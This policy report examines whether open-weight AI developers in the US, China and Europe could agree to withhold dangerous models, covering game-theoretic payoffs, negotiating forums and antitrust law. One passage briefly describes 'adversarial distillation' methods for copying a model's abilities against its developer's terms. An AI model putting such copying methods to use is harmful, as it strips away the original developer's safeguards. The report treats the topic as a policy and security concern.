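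Suppose first that a developer gets 4 by releasing alone. It then does better by releasing whether its rivals withhold (4 instead of 3) or release (2 instead of 0), so it will release however much it trusts them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer follows its own interest and gets 2, when all could have had 3 by withholding.

Now suppose that releasing alone has a payoff of only 2.5, which could happen if customers punished a company for breaking its word. Let p be the probability that all the rivals withhold. The average payoff is then 3p for withholding and 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, for releasing. Withholding is better only if 3p is greater than 2 + 0.5p, which means a developer would have to be more than 80% sure that all its rivals will withhold.

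That standard is hard to meet in a large group. If each rival is 90% likely to withhold, and they decide independently, the chance that two rivals both withhold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, just above the required 80%. With three rivals the chance falls to 73%, and the developer should release. Each of the eleven developers in this group has ten rivals, so the chance would be only 35%. It would exceed 80% only if each rival were about 98% likely to withhold.

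These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and they would differ between companies and models. But the game shows which changes would matter. A penalty for releasing is one of the most effective, because it applies whether or not others release too. If releasing alone was worth 4 and a government imposed a penalty worth 1.5, the payoff from releasing would fall to 2.5 if the developer released alone and 0.5 if others also released. The developer would then withhold if it was more than 50% sure that all its rivals would. With ten rivals, each would need to be about 93% likely to withhold.

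An agreement only to wait six months would also help, because a developer could respond to a rival's breach by publishing its own model, and so would lose less. In the version where releasing alone pays 2.5, if this raised the developer's payoff after a breach from 0 to 1, the confidence it needed that every rival would comply would drop from 80% to 67%. Three rivals who were each 90% reliable would then be enough.

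Developers also face the choice again with every new model. If releasing alone is worth 4, as in the earlier version, and one breach ends the agreement for good, a developer that breaks it gains 1 this time (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 every time after that (2 instead of 3). A developer that trusts its rivals should therefore keep to the agreement as long as it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A start-up that is running out of money might value the next round less than that. The threat to end the agreement is also unpleasant, because carrying it out means publishing more dangerous models.

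Rivals' decisions are unlikely to be independent. One famous breach could persuade several companies to release at once, and one order from Beijing could stop all six Chinese developers. If each region's government reliably controlled its own companies, Meta would have to worry about only two decisions, one in China and one in Europe. If each government were 90% likely to keep its companies from releasing weights, the chance that both would do so would again be 81%.

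The payoff of 3 for universal withholding is the most doubtful number, because some companies may prefer everyone to release. OpenAI and Google already sell closed models and would probably gain if the best free alternatives disappeared, but Z.ai might lose American customers to American services. If universal withholding were worth only 1.8 to Z.ai, it would do better by releasing even if it knew all its rivals would withhold. The others would then have to offer it something in return, such as hosting contracts in the United States, or set the threshold high enough that Z.ai could keep publishing most of its models.

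## Is there a body in which all of them could negotiate?

No existing body brings all eleven developers together. Only three of the eleven, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by American AI companies. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, admits states rather than companies, and no G7 or EU country joined at its founding. The AI summits have come closest, because seven of the eleven signed the Seoul commitments, but under those commitments each company judges its own models.

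### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company is a member.

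The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three jobs for the organization: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum doesn't lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. Most of the representatives named in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lead policy or public affairs at their companies, so they would presumably need approval from more senior people before promising to withhold a model.

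The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria that a company must meet to join. It must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of safety work, which includes publicly acknowledging the risks of such models, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

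### What the members have agreed

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of successful attacks on safeguards, and improved safety protocols.

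Sharing is voluntary. A member could tell the others that its new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, but the agreement would not require any member to withhold its model.

The members have come closer to a common threshold in biology. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an "emerging consensus" based on the members' own frameworks and discussions with outside experts. A model crosses this threshold if it can help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources can. The brief also lists abilities that testers could look for, such as helping someone acquire materials, troubleshoot a protocol or release a weapon.

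But the brief leaves "significantly" undefined, and acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement. The members' frameworks also differed in their details at the time:

| Member | Who the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
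| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person at its High level; a low-skilled person at its Critical level | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models |

A model that crosses the threshold does not have to stay private. The Forum says the threshold should mainly help developers decide when to test further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon. Someone would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

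A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* separated two questions that developers have to answer, whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. A release threshold depends on the second question, but the members' tests for acceptable risk were still loosely worded. Amazon, for instance, asked whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks.

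According to the same report, the members have trouble settling this among themselves because a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others take fewer precautions. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to such a standard without industry-wide or international standards. Google had said in its framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The other developers that matter most for an open-weight threshold are outside the Forum.

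The Frontier Model Forum has continued to publish guidance on testing and security. Its *Publications* lists 23 issue briefs and technical reports through the end of July 2026, but no title indicates a common threshold for publishing weights.

### Why are the Chinese developers and Mistral absent?

The Forum has not publicly explained any company's absence. Its criteria do not mention nationality, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

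A lack of technical ability is one of the less likely explanations. For membership, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. By most available estimates, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than twelve months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, roughly matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old, in CAISI's tests. V4 Pro would meet the definition if GPT-5 outperformed every model released at least four months before it.

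The safety criterion would be a bigger problem. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had not published safety frameworks by June 2026, so they would struggle to show that they had disclosed guidelines for evaluating and reducing severe risks. They could fix this by publishing frameworks. The criterion can't fully explain why some companies aren't members, though, because Nvidia is American, published a framework in 2025 and still isn't a member. Some companies may never have applied.

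American law may also be an obstacle. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. If six American companies are unsure what they may tell one another, they would probably be more cautious with a Chinese developer.

US trade and military-company lists could add to that caution, but their effect would depend on what each listing forbids. A ban on government contracts would not stop a company from attending a meeting, whereas a restriction on receiving American technology might stop members from sending it their test methods or details of a dangerous capability they had found. The parties could negotiate the wording of a threshold while sharing much less, so a listing might prevent full membership of the Forum but still allow an agreement. This is conjecture, since the Forum has not said that any listing affects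 who can join.

### The dispute over copying

The Forum also helps its members defend themselves against some of the companies that would have to agree to a shared threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities.

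The technique, called distillation, involves sending a stronger model many questions and training another model on its answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, or with open models whose licences allow it. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, uses that phrase for copying that typically breaks the original developer's terms. One method is to get a model to write out its reasoning step by step, so that another model can learn to reason the same way. Another is to ask it to grade other models' answers and explain its marks.

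The brief notes that people also use each of these methods for harmless reasons, which makes copying hard to detect. It names no company or country. Meserole referred to "foreign rivals" in his testimony but did not name a developer either, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. The accusations may be correct, but these accounts do not establish that any particular Chinese developer copied a model.

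Meserole warned that foreign rivals could use copying to advance faster, and that state-linked groups could then turn the resulting models against the United States. If someone publishes a copied model's weights, anyone can use its abilities without the original developer's safeguards.

The second danger gives the Forum's members a reason to want Chinese developers in an agreement on releases. OpenAI could keep a dangerous model closed and still see some of its abilities appear in an open one. But the dispute makes the Forum an awkward place to negotiate. Members would not want to tell a company they suspect of copying how they detect it, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust a group that was gathering evidence against it.

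Discussing dangerous capabilities separately from copying might help. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, though it did not say which. If this sharing covered only dangerous capabilities, a developer in Beijing could warn the others that its unreleased model had done unexpectedly well on a biological test, without anyone discussing how to catch copying. Mistral would be an easier first partner than a Chinese company because it is not on the other side of the dispute over copying.

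### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. It was still preparing to become fully operational.

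SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 of the members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The three European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country signed. China is therefore the only member home to any of the eleven developers. Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models, which also publishes large models, is outside the organisation too, since the United Arab Emirates is not on SESEC's list.

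A Council of member states makes the organisation's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It could create a group on open-weight models and invite the United States and France to observe, but neither government would have a vote, and Meta and Mistral would still have no seat.

The organisation's priorities would make a release threshold hard to discuss there. It plans to help developing countries get access to AI and to encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together. At its first summit, an Iranian official called for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A threshold would remove some of the strongest free models, and countries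 that could not afford a closed service would lose the most.

Their objection would be reasonable. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the organisation and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". An agreement among eleven developers would come close to what he warned against, even if it covered only a few dangerous models.

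The founding agreement aims to make AI "safe", so the organisation could be useful later. If China accepted a threshold elsewhere, the Council could ask other members to discourage local companies from publishing models above it. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, thinks members may end up adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. That would help if those standards included the threshold, but it would not bring in the American developers or Mistral.

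### Other places to negotiate

China's AI Industry Alliance has the opposite gap from the Frontier Model Forum, because only Chinese companies signed its safety commitments. It could be a good place for Chinese developers to agree on a position before negotiating with foreign ones, although Moonshot and Xiaomi were not among the first signatories.

The AI summits produced the Seoul commitments, the only text on red lines that developers from all three regions are known to have signed. Four of the eleven developers have not signed it: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi.

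| Body | Who takes part | How many of the eleven | What it can decide | Most relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | 3 members | Shared guidance and information | Common description of biological risk, with no duty to withhold |
| China's AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies and other organisations | 4 first signatories | Voluntary commitments, which may influence regulation | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |
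| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states, none in the G7 or EU | None; six are based in China | Matters that its member states put to the Council | No release threshold known |
| AI summits | Governments and companies | 7 signed the Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitments | Promise not to deploy above each company's own threshold |

Government testers could supply some of the technical knowledge these bodies lack. The international network of AI safety institutes is a natural place for testers to compare methods, but it would not give them the power to delay a release. It also could not settle a dispute about a Chinese model unless Chinese testers took part.

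Formal standards bodies could help define the terms. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that followed a meeting of researchers and standards experts, compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks have introduced concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds, and looks for ways the frameworks and standards could reinforce each other. A standard could specify what counts as "significant" help and how many attempts a tester must make. Developers would still have to agree to withhold the weights of any model that fails the test, or their governments would have to require it.

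Scientists can discuss these questions with fewer political constraints in unofficial dialogues such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In 2025, Chinese and Western academics on the World Internet Conference's expert committee jointly called for shared testing tools. Such groups could draft a definition of a dangerous model so that neither government had to propose one first. But their members speak for themselves and cannot commit any developer to withhold a model.

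It may be most practical to use several of these bodies for different parts of the work. The Forum and the Chinese alliance could each collect their members' objections to a draft definition, with Mistral and Nvidia consulted separately. All eleven developers could then sign a short addition to the Seoul commitments at a future summit. The addition would need to define deployment to include publishing weights, and replace each company's own threshold with a common one for at least one danger, such as helping novices create biological weapons. Because rivals would be agreeing in advance not to offer certain products, they would need legal advice before the first meeting.

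## Would an agreement to withhold weights break competition law?

Competition law would probably let developers share test results, or adopt a common test if each then decided for itself whether to publish its weights. A joint promise to withhold weights could break the law in the United States, the EU and China, although the EU and China offer clearer ways to defend it. Enforcing the promise by denying other developers hosting or chips would carry the most legal risk in all three. American AI companies asked for legal protection in 2026, and a bill in Congress would cover agreements to limit releases, but it had not become law by the start of December.

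### Why an agreement not to supply is suspicious

Competition law is based on the idea that customers do best when each company decides for itself what to sell. A cartel makes money when rivals agree to sell less, because customers then have fewer alternatives and usually pay more.

Withholding open weights could raise the prices customers pay, even though the weights themselves are free to download. Any company with servers can host an open model, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out. Suppose hosts charge $1 per million tokens for an open model, and a developer charges $3 for a somewhat better closed one. If an agreement keeps the next open model off the market, the developer can raise its price to $4 with less fear of losing customers. OpenAI and Google both sell closed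 models, so a court would see a commercial motive even if both were sincerely worried about biological weapons.

American, EU and Chinese competition law can all apply to agreements made abroad that affect competition in their own markets, so developers could not avoid these laws by signing in a country with lenient competition law. A shared threshold would affect users in all three places, so it would have to satisfy the strictest of the three laws.

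### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so a developer that decides alone to withhold a model's weights does not violate it. But the agreement need not be written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal, and they complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about developers that publicly offer to withhold weights if their rivals do.

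The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what they lost.

Some agreements between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". The plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement. The rivals cannot excuse it by showing that it did little harm or served a good cause.

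Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

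A joint promise to withhold weights looks a lot like an agreement to cut output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which supports the bill before Congress, warns that coordinated limits on release could be illegal per se. Its authors advised the bill's sponsors on it, so they have some reason to stress the legal risk. A court might well apply the rule of reason instead, because judges usually reserve automatic illegality for familiar practices, and an agreement to keep dangerous AI models off the market would be new.

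Even then, developers could not defend the agreement simply by arguing that it made the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price, so a client could not discuss fees until it had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. Without considering whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason therefore does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful.

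Developers could argue that their agreement would be narrower than the engineers'. The engineers suppressed price competition for all their work, whereas a release threshold would remove a few dangerous products and leave developers free to compete on everything else. But the Court has also struck down an agreement narrower than the engineers'. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. They said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court ruled against the dentists, partly because their argument assumed that customers would make bad choices if they got the information they wanted.

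A better defence would be that the agreement helps competition. Developers could argue that businesses will use open models more if they trust them, or that a common test helps customers compare products. These arguments support a common test more strongly than they support a ban on releasing models that fail it.

### The EU's rules and exceptions

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by "object or effect" and may affect trade between member states. One of the treaty's examples is an agreement to limit production or technical development, and a promise to withhold weights fits that description fairly well. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had harmful effects. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide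 annual turnover.

An agreement can break this rule without mentioning price. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement harmed the public, while a release threshold is meant to protect the public. But developers could not assume the Commission would ignore an agreement just because it concerned technology.

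Unlike the Sherman Act, the EU treaty has a written exception. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions, which the companies must prove:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

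The Commission has used this exception to approve an agreement among rivals not to supply a product. In the late 1990s, manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing machine sales agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. In its CECED decision of 2000, the Commission accepted that the agreement restricted competition because it took cheaper machines off the market. But it calculated that most buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefit to society was worth several times that extra cost.

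A release threshold would be harder to justify under the first two conditions, because the value of preventing an attack is harder to calculate than a saving on electricity. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors do accept some benefits to society, if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the market. That helps developers, since people who use AI models would also be among those at risk from a biological weapon. The third condition would raise the question of whether a six-month delay would be enough. The fourth would be easier to meet if weaker open models and closed services remained available.

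Under the same guidelines, an agreement on a technical standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. A common test could meet all four conditions, but a binding promise to withhold every model that failed it would not, because developers would have to comply.

The guidelines' chapter on sustainability also says that companies may agree to comply with precise requirements of a binding international treaty that a government has not fully implemented or enforced. It gives the example of a treaty ban on child labour. No treaty yet sets a precise limit on dangerous models, but if governments adopted one, developers could argue for the same treatment.

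### China's ban and exemptions

Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or sales, divide markets, restrict the development of new technology or products, or jointly boycott another company. An agreement to withhold weights could count as a limit on output. It is less clear that it would restrict development, since the developers could still build the models and sell access to them.

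Article 20's exemptions include agreements to unify product standards and agreements that serve the public interest. The law's examples of the public interest are saving energy, protecting the environment and disaster relief. Companies that rely on these exemptions must also prove that the agreement would not severely restrict competition and that consumers would share the benefits. Another exemption, for legitimate interests in foreign trade and economic cooperation, does not require that proof. Chinese developers could invoke it for an agreement with foreign rivals, although the law does not specify whether AI safety would count.

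The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the law, can fine companies between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales. Article 21 also forbids trade associations from organising unlawful agreements among their members. This ban could apply to China's AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the Chinese safety commitments, if it asked its members to make a joint promise to withhold weights.

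China's competition regulator belongs to the same government that sets AI policy, so in practice it seems unlikely to punish an agreement that the country's leaders support. Chinese developers would have less reason to expect leniency if they negotiated with American companies without the government's approval.

### Four designs, from safest to riskiest

| Design | United States | EU | China | Exposure |
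|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share test results | Rule of reason; low risk if the information is technical | Lawful if it does not reveal commercial plans | No specific ban; could be evidence of an agreement | Lowest |
| Common test, each developer decides alone | Rule of reason; risk if decisions look coordinated | Fits the guidelines on standards if open and voluntary | Exemption for common standards | Low |
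| Joint promise to withhold | Possibly illegal per se; weak safety defence | Probably needs the Article 101(3) exception | Limits output; needs an exemption | High |
| Joint promise enforced by denying hosting or chips | Group boycott, possibly illegal per se | Collective boycott; exception hard to meet | Joint boycott; needs an exemption | Highest |

Sharing test results is the safest design because it leaves every developer free to publish. One developer could tell another that its unreleased model had helped novices plan work with a pathogen, and describe the test that showed this. But the developer should not add that it had moved the launch from March to June, because its rival could then relax its own schedule. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, similarly distinguishes technical threats from discussions of release timing. Developers could reduce the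 risk further by sending their results to an independent tester, which would pass on only what the others needed to know.

A common test is a little riskier, since it may influence what companies sell. If three developers met on Monday, and on Friday all three withheld models that had failed the test, a plaintiff might claim that they had secretly agreed to withhold them. Each developer would need its own records of why it decided to withhold. The people who designed the test would also have power over their competitors, so the procedure would have to be open to developers outside the group.

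Developers who make a joint promise give up the freedom to decide alone. They could make the promise easier to defend by limiting it to one danger, such as biological weapons, letting outside testers decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, requiring a delay instead of permanent withholding, and setting an expiry date. The short addition to the Seoul commitments that developers might sign at a future summit would be a joint promise if it replaced their separate thresholds with a common one. It would look more like a common test if each developer kept the final decision.

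Denying hosting or chips would be worse because it would also harm companies that never agreed to the threshold. In a closely similar Supreme Court case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused its ceramic burner a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described an unlawful boycott, even though the association claimed to test for safety. Nvidia's chips and Google's cloud computers could be the equivalent of the gas. Either company would have more freedom to refuse a customer on its own, but it would still have to obey the rules for dominant companies.

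A developer will withhold weights more readily if it knows its rivals' plans, has their promise to do the same, and expects a penalty for any rival that breaks that promise. Each of these would make the agreement more reliable but, according to this ranking, harder to defend in court.

### What the Vitamin C case means for Chinese developers

A Chinese developer might try to avoid US liability by arguing that its government required the agreement. American courts considered such a claim for 16 years in a case about vitamin C.

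In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers for agreeing to fix prices and limit exports. The manufacturers did not deny coordinating but argued that Chinese law had required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court the same in 2006. The buyers replied that a Chinese trade body had described the arrangement as voluntary, and that China had told the World Trade Organization it stopped administering vitamin C exports in 2002.

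The trial court did not accept the ministry's account. After a jury found for the buyers in 2013, the court ordered the remaining manufacturers to pay about $147 million. An appeals court reversed this in 2016, holding that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that courts should give such an explanation "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. The factors it listed for courts to consider include how clear and well supported the explanation is and whether it matches the government's earlier statements.

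The appeals court reconsidered the case and ruled for the manufacturers in 2021, by two votes to one. This time it decided for itself that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. They could not have obeyed both Chinese and American law, so the court dismissed the case on grounds of international comity, out of respect for China's authority over its own companies.

The manufacturers won, but their defence would not help most Chinese AI developers at present. The Chinese safety commitments are voluntary and do not require anyone to withhold a model. The industry ministry encouraged those commitments, but such encouragement would probably not be enough for the defence. A clear written order to join an agreement would be much stronger evidence. If Beijing instead ordered each developer to withhold certain models, the developers could comply without an agreement among themselves, and a plaintiff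 would have less to attack.

The defence also would not cover everyone. Meta could not excuse joining an agreement by pointing to an order that Beijing had given DeepSeek. Developers without the defence would find an agreement less attractive, since American law can make each member of a conspiracy liable for all the damage.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

American developers could ask for the Justice Department's opinion before signing an agreement. In a business review letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent danger. A delay of a few months would matter less for a release threshold, because it is a long-term arrangement.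 The agencies can also speed up their reviews, as in March 2020, when they promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days. The European Commission also gives informal guidance on new questions, and in 2022 it loosened its conditions for doing so.

The main weakness of these letters is that private customers and state governments could still sue after a favourable reply from the Justice Department, though the reply would carry some weight with a judge.

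Standards bodies get more limited protection. A 2004 American law requires courts to judge a standards body's work on a standard under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the government in advance, it faces ordinary rather than triple damages. The law covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. The organisation must also use open and balanced procedures, so eleven developers could not qualify just by calling themselves a standards body. The protection would be most useful for writing a common test.

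The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the US government to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first find that a less restrictive agreement, or none at all, could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

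Congress has also let rivals discuss medical responses to pandemics under supervision. The U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination* provides a limited exemption for these discussions if the health secretary chairs the meetings and they are open to the Attorney General. A similar rule for AI would let developers negotiate a threshold with an official present who could object if they began to discuss prices. But Chinese companies would be hard to include in any American arrangement based on national defence, and none of these protections would apply to a lawsuit in Europe or China.

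### The request to Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown of development. Neither request was specifically about open weights. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI said it did not need a waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

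U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill that matters most for a release threshold, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July, before either request was made. It would exempt companies from competition law when they share information about certain AI security risks, or agree to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI. The risks include AI that could substantially help someone develop or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, so the exemption could cover a joint promise to withhold weights.

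The second part of the July bill protects the agreement itself, which goes further than the version Representative Bob Latta proposed in June. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay.

Developers would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they started, and describe the risk and the restriction. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of the action. A company that also sells closed models could struggle to prove this, because the agreement would protect its sales whatever its reasons for signing.

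The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk. Since the bill's list of risks includes threatening uses of AI by China, the Justice Department might argue that withholding American weights would lead more people to use Chinese models.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, includes an endorsement from Google, and says that the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts and price-fixing. In the bill's text, however, that prohibition applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for limiting releases has no such clause, so it is uncertain whether that exemption could protect an agreement to deny hosting to an outsider.

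A Chinese developer might not qualify for the exemption. The bill takes its definition of protected entities from a 2015 cybersecurity law, and that definition includes private companies but excludes foreign powers. DeepSeek could claim to be a private company, but a plaintiff might challenge the same claim from Z.ai, which has received money from state investors. Using a law against Chinese espionage to protect an agreement with Chinese companies would also be politically awkward.

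The bill's progress is hard to follow. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists no later action. On 17 September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the defence bill had absorbed the Banks–Schiff proposal. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so the exemption could still be dropped. If it were, its sponsors would have to start again in January in a Congress with Democratic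 majorities in both houses.

### Have the agencies given any guidance?

In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and they have not yet replaced them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on a new version.

They might also update a 2014 statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who is in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, said in September that the administration was considering this, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He added that any leading AI company that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked. Woodward may not make the final decision, because President Trump nominated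 Adam Candeub in July to lead the department's antitrust division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

An updated statement would help developers share test results. It would help less with a joint promise to withhold weights, because the 2014 statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack, and did not allow companies to coordinate what they sold. Guidance also did not settle the matter for cybersecurity, since Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat information in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement.

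### Is the danger overstated?

Several former US antitrust enforcers think developers are exaggerating the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

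In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business lobby's question opposed a special exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards body could handle safety under existing law. Another worried about letting the agencies weigh safety against harm to competition and suggested that the *Professional Engineers* decision might forbid it.

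These views are convincing for shared test results and common tests, but less reassuring about a joint promise to withhold weights. Kanter also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and Mondaq's commentary distinguishes sharing information about threats from agreeing on output or release timing. So companies could be too nervous about ordinary safety work and still take a legal risk if they agreed to withhold weights.

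Too much caution about competition law is also harmful. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter the copying of their models. If their lawyers won't allow that conversation, they are unlikely to approve talks with DeepSeek about which models to withhold.

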